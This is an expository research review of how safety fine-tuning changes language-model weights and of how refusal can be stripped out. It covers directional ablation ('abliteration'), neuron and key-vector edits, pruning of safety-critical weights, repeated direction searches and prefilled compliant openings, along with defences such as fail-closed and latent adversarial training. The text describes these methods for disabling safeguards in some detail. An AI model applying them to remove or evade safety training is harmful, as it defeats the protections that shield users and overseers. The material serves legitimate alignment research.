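The same problem with baselines affects refusal. Pan and colleagues report that the largest component of the change predicted, with high accuracy in the later layers, whether their trained model would refuse. That model correctly refused or answered about 90% of the time, so a probe that detected only whether a prompt was harmful would also predict its refusals with about 90% accuracy. A better test would be whether the probe can distinguish harmful prompts that the model refuses from harmful prompts that it answers, because a probe that detects only harmfulness could not do this.

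## Where training changes the weights

Directions in the hidden states show what a trained model computes, but training acts on the weights. Comparing a model's weights before and after training shows exactly what changed, although finding out which changes matter takes further experiments. The most detailed early work of this kind is about toxic language rather than refusal.

### How DPO reduces toxic language

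Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from OpenAI with 24 layers. They wrote each MLP block as a sum over its 4,096 neurons:

MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ·h)

Each neuron has two weight vectors, a key k and a value v. The dot product k·h measures how well the hidden state h matches the key, and the function f turns that product into an activation m. The block then adds m times the value vector to the hidden state.

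The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these made insults and swear words more likely. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO left the toxic value vectors almost intact. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99. But the toxic neurons were less active, because the hidden states had moved away from those neurons' key vectors. This shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of the neurons involved were inactive on these prompts, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation rather than zero, so it still adds a little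 to the hidden state.

Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458. Leaving aside bias terms, this edit mainly makes the neurons respond more strongly to hidden states that already activated them, because scaling a key vector by ten does not change the sign of its dot product with a hidden state. Lee and colleagues instead describe the edit as enlarging the region of hidden states that activates these neurons. The result shows that the trained model can still produce toxic text after a very small edit, but the edit does not reverse the changes DPO made.

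In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. In the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three larger models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores. For the last column, the researchers did the same with every MLP neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen after DPO.

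| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. These results fit Lee and colleagues' account of small, scattered changes better than the idea that the changes work mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons.

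Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction to four groups of neurons. They sorted neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity, and by whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Every neuron fits one of these four combinations, so together the groups contain all the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52% to 58% of the MLP neurons in each model. The rest moved towards toxicity. Patching only the four groups leaves those neurons out, so it can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. The close match in the last column is therefore partly due to how the researchers chose the neurons.

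Their editing experiment is better evidence that tiny changes add up. Without training the models, they changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that lowers toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, but slightly worsened a measure of text quality.

Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading small changes across so many neurons leaves the model fragile, because a small disturbance anywhere could bring the toxicity back. They did not test this. However, if a couple of hundred thousand neurons each contribute a little, losing a few should have little effect, and random disturbances would partly cancel out.

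Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads its changes thinly because its loss keeps the model close to the reference model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint, and in an earlier study of synthetic tasks it produced concentrated changes in late layers. If they are right, the training method would affect how widely a disposition is spread across the weights. But neither group trained an SFT model on the same data.

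### SFT, DPO and unlearning on the same synthetic data

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared training objectives using a small transformer and an artificial language. Each input combined tokens for a task, comparable to "design", with tokens for an object, comparable to "bicycle" or "bomb". Only the combination determined whether an input was unsafe, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "give the history of bombs" is not. The researchers first trained the model to carry out the tasks, then to respond to unsafe inputs with a single "null" token, which represented a refusal.

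They did this last step with SFT, with DPO and with unlearning, whose loss is

unlearning loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − γ · SFT loss on y⁻

The second term rewards the model for making the rejected output less probable, and γ sets that term's weight. All three methods used the same inputs and preferred outputs, and DPO and unlearning also used the rejected outputs. This experiment therefore compares the losses more cleanly than the nine-model experiment does.

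The researchers studied the change in the first weight matrix of the MLP blocks in the last two layers, ΔW = W(after) − W(before). The changes were small under all three methods, and their outputs were mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce. Some of this would happen by chance, because this matrix normally has more outputs than inputs and so cannot reach every output direction. But ordinary instruction training changed the matrix in such directions much less. ΔW·h was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones, so safety training had added a new signal that appeared mainly on unsafe inputs. After training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in the activations for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs.

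DPO and unlearning separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs more widely than SFT did, and made the model harder to jailbreak. The DPO update also responded more strongly to unsafe inputs. But raising DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00001 to 0.0001 widened the separation too. Moving the SFT model's weights further in the direction SFT had changed them, using W(before) + αΔW with α above 1, made the model substantially more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

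Both results suggest that SFT and DPO differed mostly in how far they moved the weights, and less in the kind of change they made. The loss formulas also suggest this, because the DPO gradient takes longer to approach zero.

A larger weight change helps only if the input triggers it. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those for safe inputs, and ΔW barely responded to them. One kind of attack, which mixed safe and unsafe content in the text tokens, succeeded 97.2% of the time even against models trained with DPO at the higher learning rate.

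Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with Meta's chat versions. This supports the general finding but not the comparison between methods, because each chat model was produced by one complete training recipe. Real refusals also vary in wording and are many tokens long, which could make the losses behave less alike than they did here.

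### Moving weights from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training, to find which weights are enough to make it refuse. They used two pairs of models. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The second was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and a model fine-tuned on safety data.

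For each test, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The table shows how many of these prompts the combined models refused after receiving either all the attention weights or all the MLP weights.

| Prompt set | Qwen, attention | Qwen, MLP | Llama, attention | Llama, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
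| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

Transplanting MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting attention weights in every comparison. In a larger test with 100 prompts on the Qwen pair, MLP weights restored 61 refusals and attention weights restored 8. The MLP weights also carried over mistaken refusals. On 100 harmless prompts chosen because the safety-trained model refused them, the model with transplanted MLP weights refused 33 and the one with transplanted attention weights refused 2.

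These results show where most of the transferable refusal was, but they don't show that an individual MLP weight matters more than an attention weight. The MLP blocks contain roughly four times as many weights as the attention layers in Llama and seven times in Qwen, so the MLP transplant replaced far more of the model.

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the untrained model, they added whichever block increased refusals most, then the next best, and so on. They ran this search for both pairs on all three prompt sets, and layers 8 to 11 came first all six times.

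This is less decisive than it sounds. On SGXSTest, layers 8 to 11 restored three refusals in the Qwen pair, but four other blocks each restored three as well. In the Llama pair, no block restored any refusals on that set, so the researchers must have broken the tie with their secondary criterion, the number of answers that were safe without being refusals. In the 100-prompt test, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11, while all the MLP blocks together restored 61. The effect was somewhat concentrated in the middle of the network, but most of it required many layers. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, late MLP blocks stood out instead, but the team searched mainly in late layers and exchanged activations rather than weights.

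In five of the six searches, adding a block sometimes lowered the number of refusals. For the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, six blocks restored 24 refusals and all seven restored 19. On the 100 prompts, the drop was only from 64 to 61. Some weights from the trained model may work well only alongside others from the same model, but chance would also produce small drops. The models generated answers with some randomness, and at each step the researchers kept the best of several noisy scores, which tends to inflate the result. This didn't happen at the last step because only one block was left to add.

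The study does not vary the training method, and neither pair includes versions trained with SFT and DPO on the same data. Zong and colleagues say that the safety-trained model in the Llama pair was built on the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the other model in the pair was the raw base model, the transplants carried over Meta's post-training as well as the later safety training.

### The search for directions that serve only safety

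A set of weights can be enough to produce refusal and also serve many other functions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights that serve only safety. Several proposed defences are designed to protect such directions during later training, on the assumption that they exist.

The researchers used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the base model and the developer's aligned version and ranked the directions of change by size. They then trained the aligned model further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along the top-ranked directions. If those directions were specific to safety, keeping only that part should have preserved much of the harmful training and little of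 the mathematics training.

In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the top quarter of the directions preserved 46% of the rise in harmfulness and 43% of the gain in mathematics, while a random quarter preserved about 20% of each. Because the top directions preserved more of both changes, Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect learning in general.

Their results for Llama-2 7B differ more between harmful training and mathematics training. The top quarter preserved about 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions, and about 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30%. The larger advantage over random directions for harmful training suggests some connection with safety in that model. But these directions are far from specific to safety, because they also affect mathematics.

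The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change along the top directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability declined together. They also compared the main directions of different updates. The harmful-training update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update, although harmful training and alignment change safety in opposite ways.

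To check whether the training method mattered, the researchers trained Llama-3.2 1B for safety with DPO, repeated the weight experiments, and found the same pattern. They had already found similar results in two base models that they safety-trained with SFT on safe answers. This is some evidence that SFT and DPO both entangle safety with general learning, but the DPO test covers only the smallest model, and the SFT versions were barely safe. In Llama-2 7B, SFT lowered harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74.

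#### How both results can hold

Zong and colleagues found that some parts of the network contribute more to refusal than others. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions in which the weights change are not specific to safety. Both findings can hold, because the same MLP block can be important for refusal and mathematics. The transplanted MLP weights also carried more than the desired behaviour, since 33 mistaken refusals came with them.

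It is harder to reconcile Ponkshe and colleagues with Jain and colleagues, who found weight changes that responded specifically to unsafe inputs. The explanation may be that a weight matrix has an input side and an output side. The simplest possible update adds

ΔW·h = (v·h) u

to the output, so v determines which inputs trigger the update and u determines what it writes. Suppose safety training and mathematics training produce updates with the same u but perpendicular vs. They write to the same direction but respond to different inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas compare directions on one side only, which is the output side if the matrices have their usual layout. They would find complete overlap in this example. Jain and colleagues found the selectivity on the input side. A test of both sides on the same models could show whether safety updates in large models have distinctive triggers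 even though they share output directions with other skills.

The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is also compatible with these results. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction in the hidden states can control refusal in one finished model, but they dispute that this direction is specific to safety and that it stays in place when the weights change.

### How many weights change

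*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a large difference in how many weights each training method changes. The paper compares publicly released models before and after each stage of training, and counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which in the paper includes DPO and ORPO, usually left more than two thirds unchanged.

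| Training | Model | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after SFT | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4 |
| DPO after SFT | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2 |
| ORPO | Mistral-7B | 76.9 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 68.5 |
| SFT on the model's own selected answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2 |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers | Zephyr-7B | 7.7 |

In the last two rows, SFT changed few weights when the model trained on its own answers, and DPO changed nearly all of them when the answers were unlike the model's own, so the loss alone does not determine how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main factor is how likely the model already was to produce the training answers. If they are right, self-critique training could also change few weights when the model learns from its own revisions, even with SFT.

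Mukherjee and colleagues found that training with GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the KL term and 68.8% without it, which counts against the idea that the term limits the changes. This does not directly refute Lee and colleagues, who were explaining why the changes were small and spread over many layers, not how many weights stayed the same. The ORPO model is a problem for Mukherjee and colleagues' own explanation because it left most weights unchanged even though it started from a raw pre-trained model and learned from a fixed dataset without earlier SFT.

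The few weights that changed were enough to reproduce the training. When a DPO run was repeated with only those weights allowed to change, 94% of the weights matched the original run, and the rest differed by less than 0.0001. The sets of weights changed by two DPO runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

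#### Rounding and learning rates

Later work suggests that many of the weights that seem unchanged may have moved too little for the change to be stored. Developers usually store models in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a weight's stored value doesn't change in this format unless the weight moves by at least about 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by roughly 0.00008. At the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, around 0.000003, a single step is far too small. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps add up, but for many weights the total is still too small to change the bfloat16 value.

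The same study found that the gradients in reinforcement learning are dense, meaning they push on most weights, and that the learning rate mainly determines how many weights visibly change. It cites an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which the sparsity disappeared when training was done entirely in a more precise format. Sasaki and Sato's explanation, that most entries of a DPO gradient are close to zero, may therefore be unnecessary. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own DPO run. Because they compared released models, they could not match the learning rates of the SFT and reinforcement learning stages, so part of the contrast between the stages may come from step size.

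The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. When Mukherjee and colleagues counted nearly every recorded difference, the share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, but only from 81.4% to 76.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates a real difference but does not cause it. It says that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tends to avoid a matrix's principal weights, those that contribute most to its strongest directions, whereas SFT does not. The visible changes overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarises the theory as a combination of three causes: small steps limited by a KL constraint, the structure that pre-training left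 in the weights, and rounding.

Researchers also disagree about where the changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes most of its changes in intermediate layers, while Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that separately trained SFT models converge on shared directions of change, but models trained separately by reinforcement learning do not. This need not conflict with the overlap between Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, because two runs can change many of the same weights by different amounts or with opposite signs.

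Most of this later work concerns mathematics and similar tasks with checkable answers. Training a model to refuse may require a larger change in behaviour, especially if the model used to comply, and could therefore change more weights. None of this work compared SFT and DPO for refusal while keeping the answers, learning rate and number format the same.

### Sparsity, rank and removal

The sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found were also almost full-rank, at more than 99% of the maximum. An update can be both because sparsity depends on how many weights change, while rank is the number of independent directions in the change. For example, changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns alters one weight in 4,096, but the update has full rank because each change affects a different direction. Adding 0.01 to every weight instead gives an update of rank 1, because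 all its rows are the same.

An update can also have full rank while being concentrated in a few directions, because rank counts every direction, however small. Suppose an update changes the first number on the diagonal by 10 and each of the others by 0.01. Its rank is 4,096, but the first direction accounts for more than 99% of the squared change, so its effective rank at that threshold is 1. Mukherjee and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a low effective rank, and with Pan and colleagues' finding that a few directions account for most of the shift in activations. That finding could hold even if the weight change were equally large in every direction, because typical prompts might activate only a few of them.

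Neither measure shows how easily someone could remove what the model learned. DPO's changes to GPT-2 were spread over many layers, but editing seven neurons was enough to bring back the toxic text. Arditi and colleagues likewise removed refusal by deleting one direction, without knowing which weights safety training had changed. A widely spread update is easy to counter if all its parts feed into one signal.

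A sparse update could be hard to remove cleanly. Someone with the original weights can restore them, whether the update changed 5% of them or all of them. Without the originals, they would first have to find the weights that changed, and deleting those could damage other abilities that depend on them.

Pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, tests this more directly. According to Zong and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2024) separated the weights that matter for safety from those that matter for general ability. The safety-critical regions made up about 3% of the parameters, or 2.5% of the ranks when the researchers removed directions from the weight matrices instead. Removing these regions was enough to undo a model's safety training. Safety and general ability were also easier to tell apart in MLP layers than in attention layers.

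According to Ponkshe and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that freezing these critical weights during further training is not enough to preserve safety. The effect of the frozen weights still depends on the hidden states they receive, which further training can change. Refusal could then disappear much as toxicity did in GPT-2, where DPO left the toxic neurons in place and changed what reached them.

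## Whether refusal survives the removal of a direction

A refusal signal can be spread over several directions and still be easy to remove. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal reaches 1. If two directions contribute 0.6 each, the total is 1.2 and the model refuses, but removing either direction leaves only 0.6, so the model complies. If the two contribute 1.5 and 1.2, the model still refuses after losing either one, so refusal is redundant as well as distributed.

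Even the second model could fail the usual test. Suppose every harmful prompt produces 1.5 along the first direction and 1.2 along the second, and harmless prompts produce neither. The difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts then points along (1.5, 1.2). Removing this one direction removes both contributions, because the whole signal lies along it. The second direction is a useful backup only if it does not rise and fall with the first, or if later layers can produce it on their own.

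Most of the evidence on redundancy comes from attempts to defend open models against directional ablation, which its users often call "abliteration". None of these studies compares SFT with DPO, but some change the training data while keeping the loss the same, which most comparisons of training methods don't do.

### Safety data in pre-training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built safety into pre-training instead of adding it afterwards. They used a classifier to separate safe from unsafe web text, rewrote unsafe text as safer narratives, and added synthetic refusals to the pre-training data. They applied different combinations of these steps to SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model.

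Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six of the resulting variants and four ordinary chat models. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after removing a direction, and had GPT-5 classify the answers as refusals or non-refusals. The table summarises how the removal affected refusals of harmful prompts in the six variants.

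| Pre-training data | Effect of ablation on refusals |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Refusals fell |
| Only text rated safe | Refusals fell |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | Many refusals lost, from the highest starting level |
| The same, with tags marking harmful content | Small change from a high level |
| The same, with refusals but no tags | Smaller loss than without refusals |
| The same, with both tags and refusals | Smallest change of the six |

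All the models refused few harmless prompts before and after ablation, so the more robust variants were not simply refusing everything.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile approach. But none of the six variants used refusal training alone. Both variants with refusals also had filtered and rewritten text, and adding refusals to that mixture made the model more robust. The closest case is probably the standard SmolLM2 chat model, which had no safety pre-training and lost many of its refusals. The results suggest that rewritten text gives little protection by itself and more when combined with tags or refusals.

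The variants differed in their pre-training runs as well as their data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of both in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pre-training runs, three for each of 25 datasets. The dataset explained an estimated 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, and differences between runs on the same dataset explained another 32%. These estimates are imprecise and do not concern ablation, but they show that one run per dataset is a weak basis for comparison. With only 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

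A bigger problem is how Agnihotri and colleagues chose the direction. They centred the hidden states within each class, subtracting the harmful average from the states for harmful prompts and the harmless average from the states for harmless ones. This erases the difference between the two averages, which is how researchers usually define the refusal direction. For example, if harmful prompts have values of 9 and 11 and harmless ones have −1 and 1, both groups end up with −1 and 1. Agnihotri and colleagues then removed the direction along which the centred states varied most, which could reflect something like the prompts' topic rather than refusal.

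Removing this direction reduced refusals in several models, so it must have overlapped with refusal in those models. In others it may not have overlapped. Qwen3-14B lost no refusals, whereas Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, used the ordinary difference in averages on the smaller Qwen3-8B and got harmful answers to 90.7% of requests. A lack of overlap could also explain why some safety-pretrained variants appear robust.

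### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues changed the wording of refusals and kept the SFT loss. They trained three chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts with long refusals written by GPT-4o, and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers. They then computed new directions for each trained model and removed the one that reduced refusals most while leaving over 70% of answers coherent. The table gives percentages before and after ablation.

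| Model | Refusals, standard version | Refusals, long-refusal version | Coherent answers, long-refusal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 100.0 → 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 100.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 96.2 |

The judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it could have counted nonsense as a refusal, but that cannot explain the main result. Even if it counted every incoherent answer as a refusal, about 82% of Llama's answers and almost 90% of Qwen2.5-3B's were both coherent and safe. However, ablation did more damage to other abilities in the long-refusal versions of Llama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by about 5 points, compared with about 1 point in the standard versions.

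SFT without a preference loss can therefore produce refusals that survive this test. It is less clear that the wording made the difference, because no control group had the same extra training on short refusals.

Abu Shairah and colleagues believe that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction and that longer ones spread it out. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the direction reduced this distance by 33.9 in the standard version but only by 7.7 in the long-refusal version, so the direction carried less of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the long-refusal version. They did not measure how many directions carried the rest.

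The refusal signal may also have moved later in the text. A long refusal opens with a neutral overview, much like an ordinary answer, so the signal need not be present at the end of the prompt, where the researchers looked for directions. It could arise while the model writes the overview, just as it can arise during a reasoning model's reasoning. Computing the direction just before the sentence that declines the request would help distinguish a delayed signal from a distributed one.

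### Disturbing hidden states during training

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected a different kind of training to scatter the refusal signal. Latent adversarial training repeatedly looks for a small disturbance δ to the hidden states that makes the model's loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss despite the disturbance:

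minimise over weights: the largest value of L(h + δ), for δ no longer than ε

Here L is the training loss, h is a hidden state and ε limits the size of the disturbance. The researchers trained one version of Llama-2-7B-chat while disturbing its fourth layer and, for comparison, a second version while disturbing its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

Latent adversarial training concentrated the differences between hidden states on paired harmful and harmless prompts in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in these differences after the training, compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% in the version with disturbed embeddings.

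They then removed directions and tested each model on 520 harmful requests. They also swapped directions between models. The table shows the percentage of requests each model still refused.

| Model | Own direction removed | Standard model's direction removed | Latent adversarial model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Disturbed embeddings | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
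| Latent adversarial training | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues say that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction than the standard model. But the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, so the evidence is weak.

Removing the latent adversarial model's direction from the standard model eliminated more of its refusals than removing its own direction, so its own was not the best one for disabling refusal. The version with disturbed embeddings looked the most robust at 38.1%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the latent adversarial model's direction was removed instead. If we compare the models by the most damaging direction tested on each, the order reverses, and latent adversarial training comes out slightly ahead with 16.9%.

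Concentrating the signal may therefore have made the refusal direction easier to estimate without making refusal more dependent on it. Removing the most damaging direction left each of the three models with less than a fifth of its refusals, so the experiment gives little sign of redundancy. It also covers only one base model, with one training run per method.

### Training a model to refuse without its known directions

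Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, explicitly trained models for redundancy, so that they would keep refusing when they lost part of the refusal signal. In engineering, a fail-closed system defaults to the safe state when part of it breaks.

Their training has up to ten rounds. At the start of each round, they use the gradient-based search developed by Wollschläger and colleagues to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while removing every listed direction from its hidden states. The model can lower its loss only by refusing in some other way. On 4,700 harmless prompts they remove nothing and penalise the model for drifting from its original answers:

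loss = SFT loss on refusals, with all listed directions removed + λ · KL(π₀, π) on harmless prompts

As before, π₀ is the original model and π the model in training. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1.

They compared this with a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use the older ones. After training Llama-3-8B both ways, they removed all ten directions. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 1% with the full method and from 0% to 97% with the variant.

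Yet both models had several directions that could trigger refusal. In each model, five of the ten directions reduced the share of harmless prompts answered to below 80% when added one at a time. A direction's ability to trigger refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model has a backup, and the same applies to the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

The 1% result comes from a test close to what the method optimised for, since training had rewarded the model for refusing without these directions. The test also doesn't show that the ten directions back one another up. If the model refuses with all ten removed, something outside the list must be producing the refusal. The last five directions were almost inactive on the prompts tested, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot capture. To show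 that the listed directions are redundant, they would need to leave one in place at a time and disable everything else that can produce refusal.

A fairer test is to recompute the directions from the finished models. Coalson and Hong did this in two ways, by averaging hidden states and by gradient search. They also tested other defences, including a version of latent adversarial training with disturbances aimed at particular harmful behaviours, and augmented refusal training, which applies SFT to answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. The table gives the attack success rate in percent after ablation.

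| Model | Search method | No defence | Augmented refusal training | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | averaging | 66.5 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| | gradient | 63.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | averaging | 92.0 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 0.0 |
| | gradient | 93.0 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | averaging | 91.0 | 1.5 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| | gradient | 93.0 | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.5 |
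| Gemma-2-9B | averaging | 60.0 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | gradient | 44.0 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Fail-closed training had the best overall record, but augmented refusal training, which changes only the data, came close in three of the four models. It also made those three models over-refuse. They answered only 26% to 40% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 46% to 92% after fail-closed training. Part of that gap may come from the data, because Coalson and Hong included 200 other XSTest prompts in their training data. In Gemma-2-9B, augmented refusal training caused no over-refusal but gave much weaker protection.

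Fail-closed training also made refusal harder to remove by disabling individual neurons. In three of the four original models tested, disabling neurons could raise attack success to at least 85% while reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. After the training, reaching that level reduced accuracy by about 19%. The training thus seems to have given refusal some backup against the loss of neurons as well as directions.

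Refusal in the fail-closed Llama-3-8B had backups across directions, but it still depended heavily on the opening of the answer. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue, it produced harmful text in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases.

### When surviving ablation is misleading

A model can keep refusing after ablation, with its original refusal mechanism unchanged, if researchers remove the wrong direction. As a defence based on this, Muhamed and colleagues altered a few little-used MLP neurons so that harmful prompts produced a strong extra signal, perpendicular to the refusal direction. Standard ablation removes the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and after the edit that difference pointed mostly towards the extra signal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edit cut attack success after standard ablation from 85.1%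 to 1.8%, without retraining the model's existing weights.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, hid the signal differently, replacing it with random patterns and adjusting later layers to respond to them as they had to the original signal. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation lowered a refusal score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The edit also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%. Neither defence was designed to give the model a second way to refuse, so a high refusal rate after ablation is not by itself a sign of redundancy.

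Searching for a new direction after each removal is a stronger test. Muhamed and colleagues repeated the search up to eight times on defended versions of Llama-3-8B, each time removing all the directions found so far. Three defences that involve retraining had held attack success to between 1% and 5% under standard ablation, which removes only one direction. In the repeated test, attack success against them peaked at 58%, 60% and 75%. It reached 65% against a version of the decoy defence designed for repeated attacks. When Coalson and Hong tested fresh directions, they removed them one at a time, so their results don't show how well fail-closed training would hold up under a repeated search.

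*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that a defence can also look strong because researchers computed the direction from too narrow a set of prompts.

Models that produce nonsense can also skew the results in either direction, depending on the scoring. A judge that looks for unsafe content counts nonsense as a success for the defence, because it contains no harmful advice. A judge that looks for a clear refusal, as in the safety pre-training study, may count it as compliance. When Muhamed and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to Yi-1.5-9B, attack success was 0% after ablation, but the model also answered only 0.4% of harmless XSTest prompts and scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality on which the undefended model scored 7.92. Abbas and colleagues saw many invalid answers when they removed directions at layers 2 to 4 of their latent adversarial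 model.

### The roles of loss, data and explicit redundancy

These experiments give no reason to think that preference optimization protects refusal better than SFT. Training on long refusals and fail-closed training both rely on the SFT loss, and both produced models that kept refusing after the removal of a direction, which had stopped the original models from refusing. Arditi and colleagues and Du and colleagues compared finished chat models that differed in more than their training method, so their comparisons can't isolate its effect.

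The case that training data matters is stronger but incomplete. Results on safety pre-training and long refusals suggest that the text a model is trained on affects how easily ablation removes its refusals, but both have other possible explanations. Coalson and Hong found a further sign within their own method, where training Gemma-2-2B on its own answers gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate than training it on fixed answers from other sources. They think the fixed answers taught the model differences in style that interfered with new refusal mechanisms.

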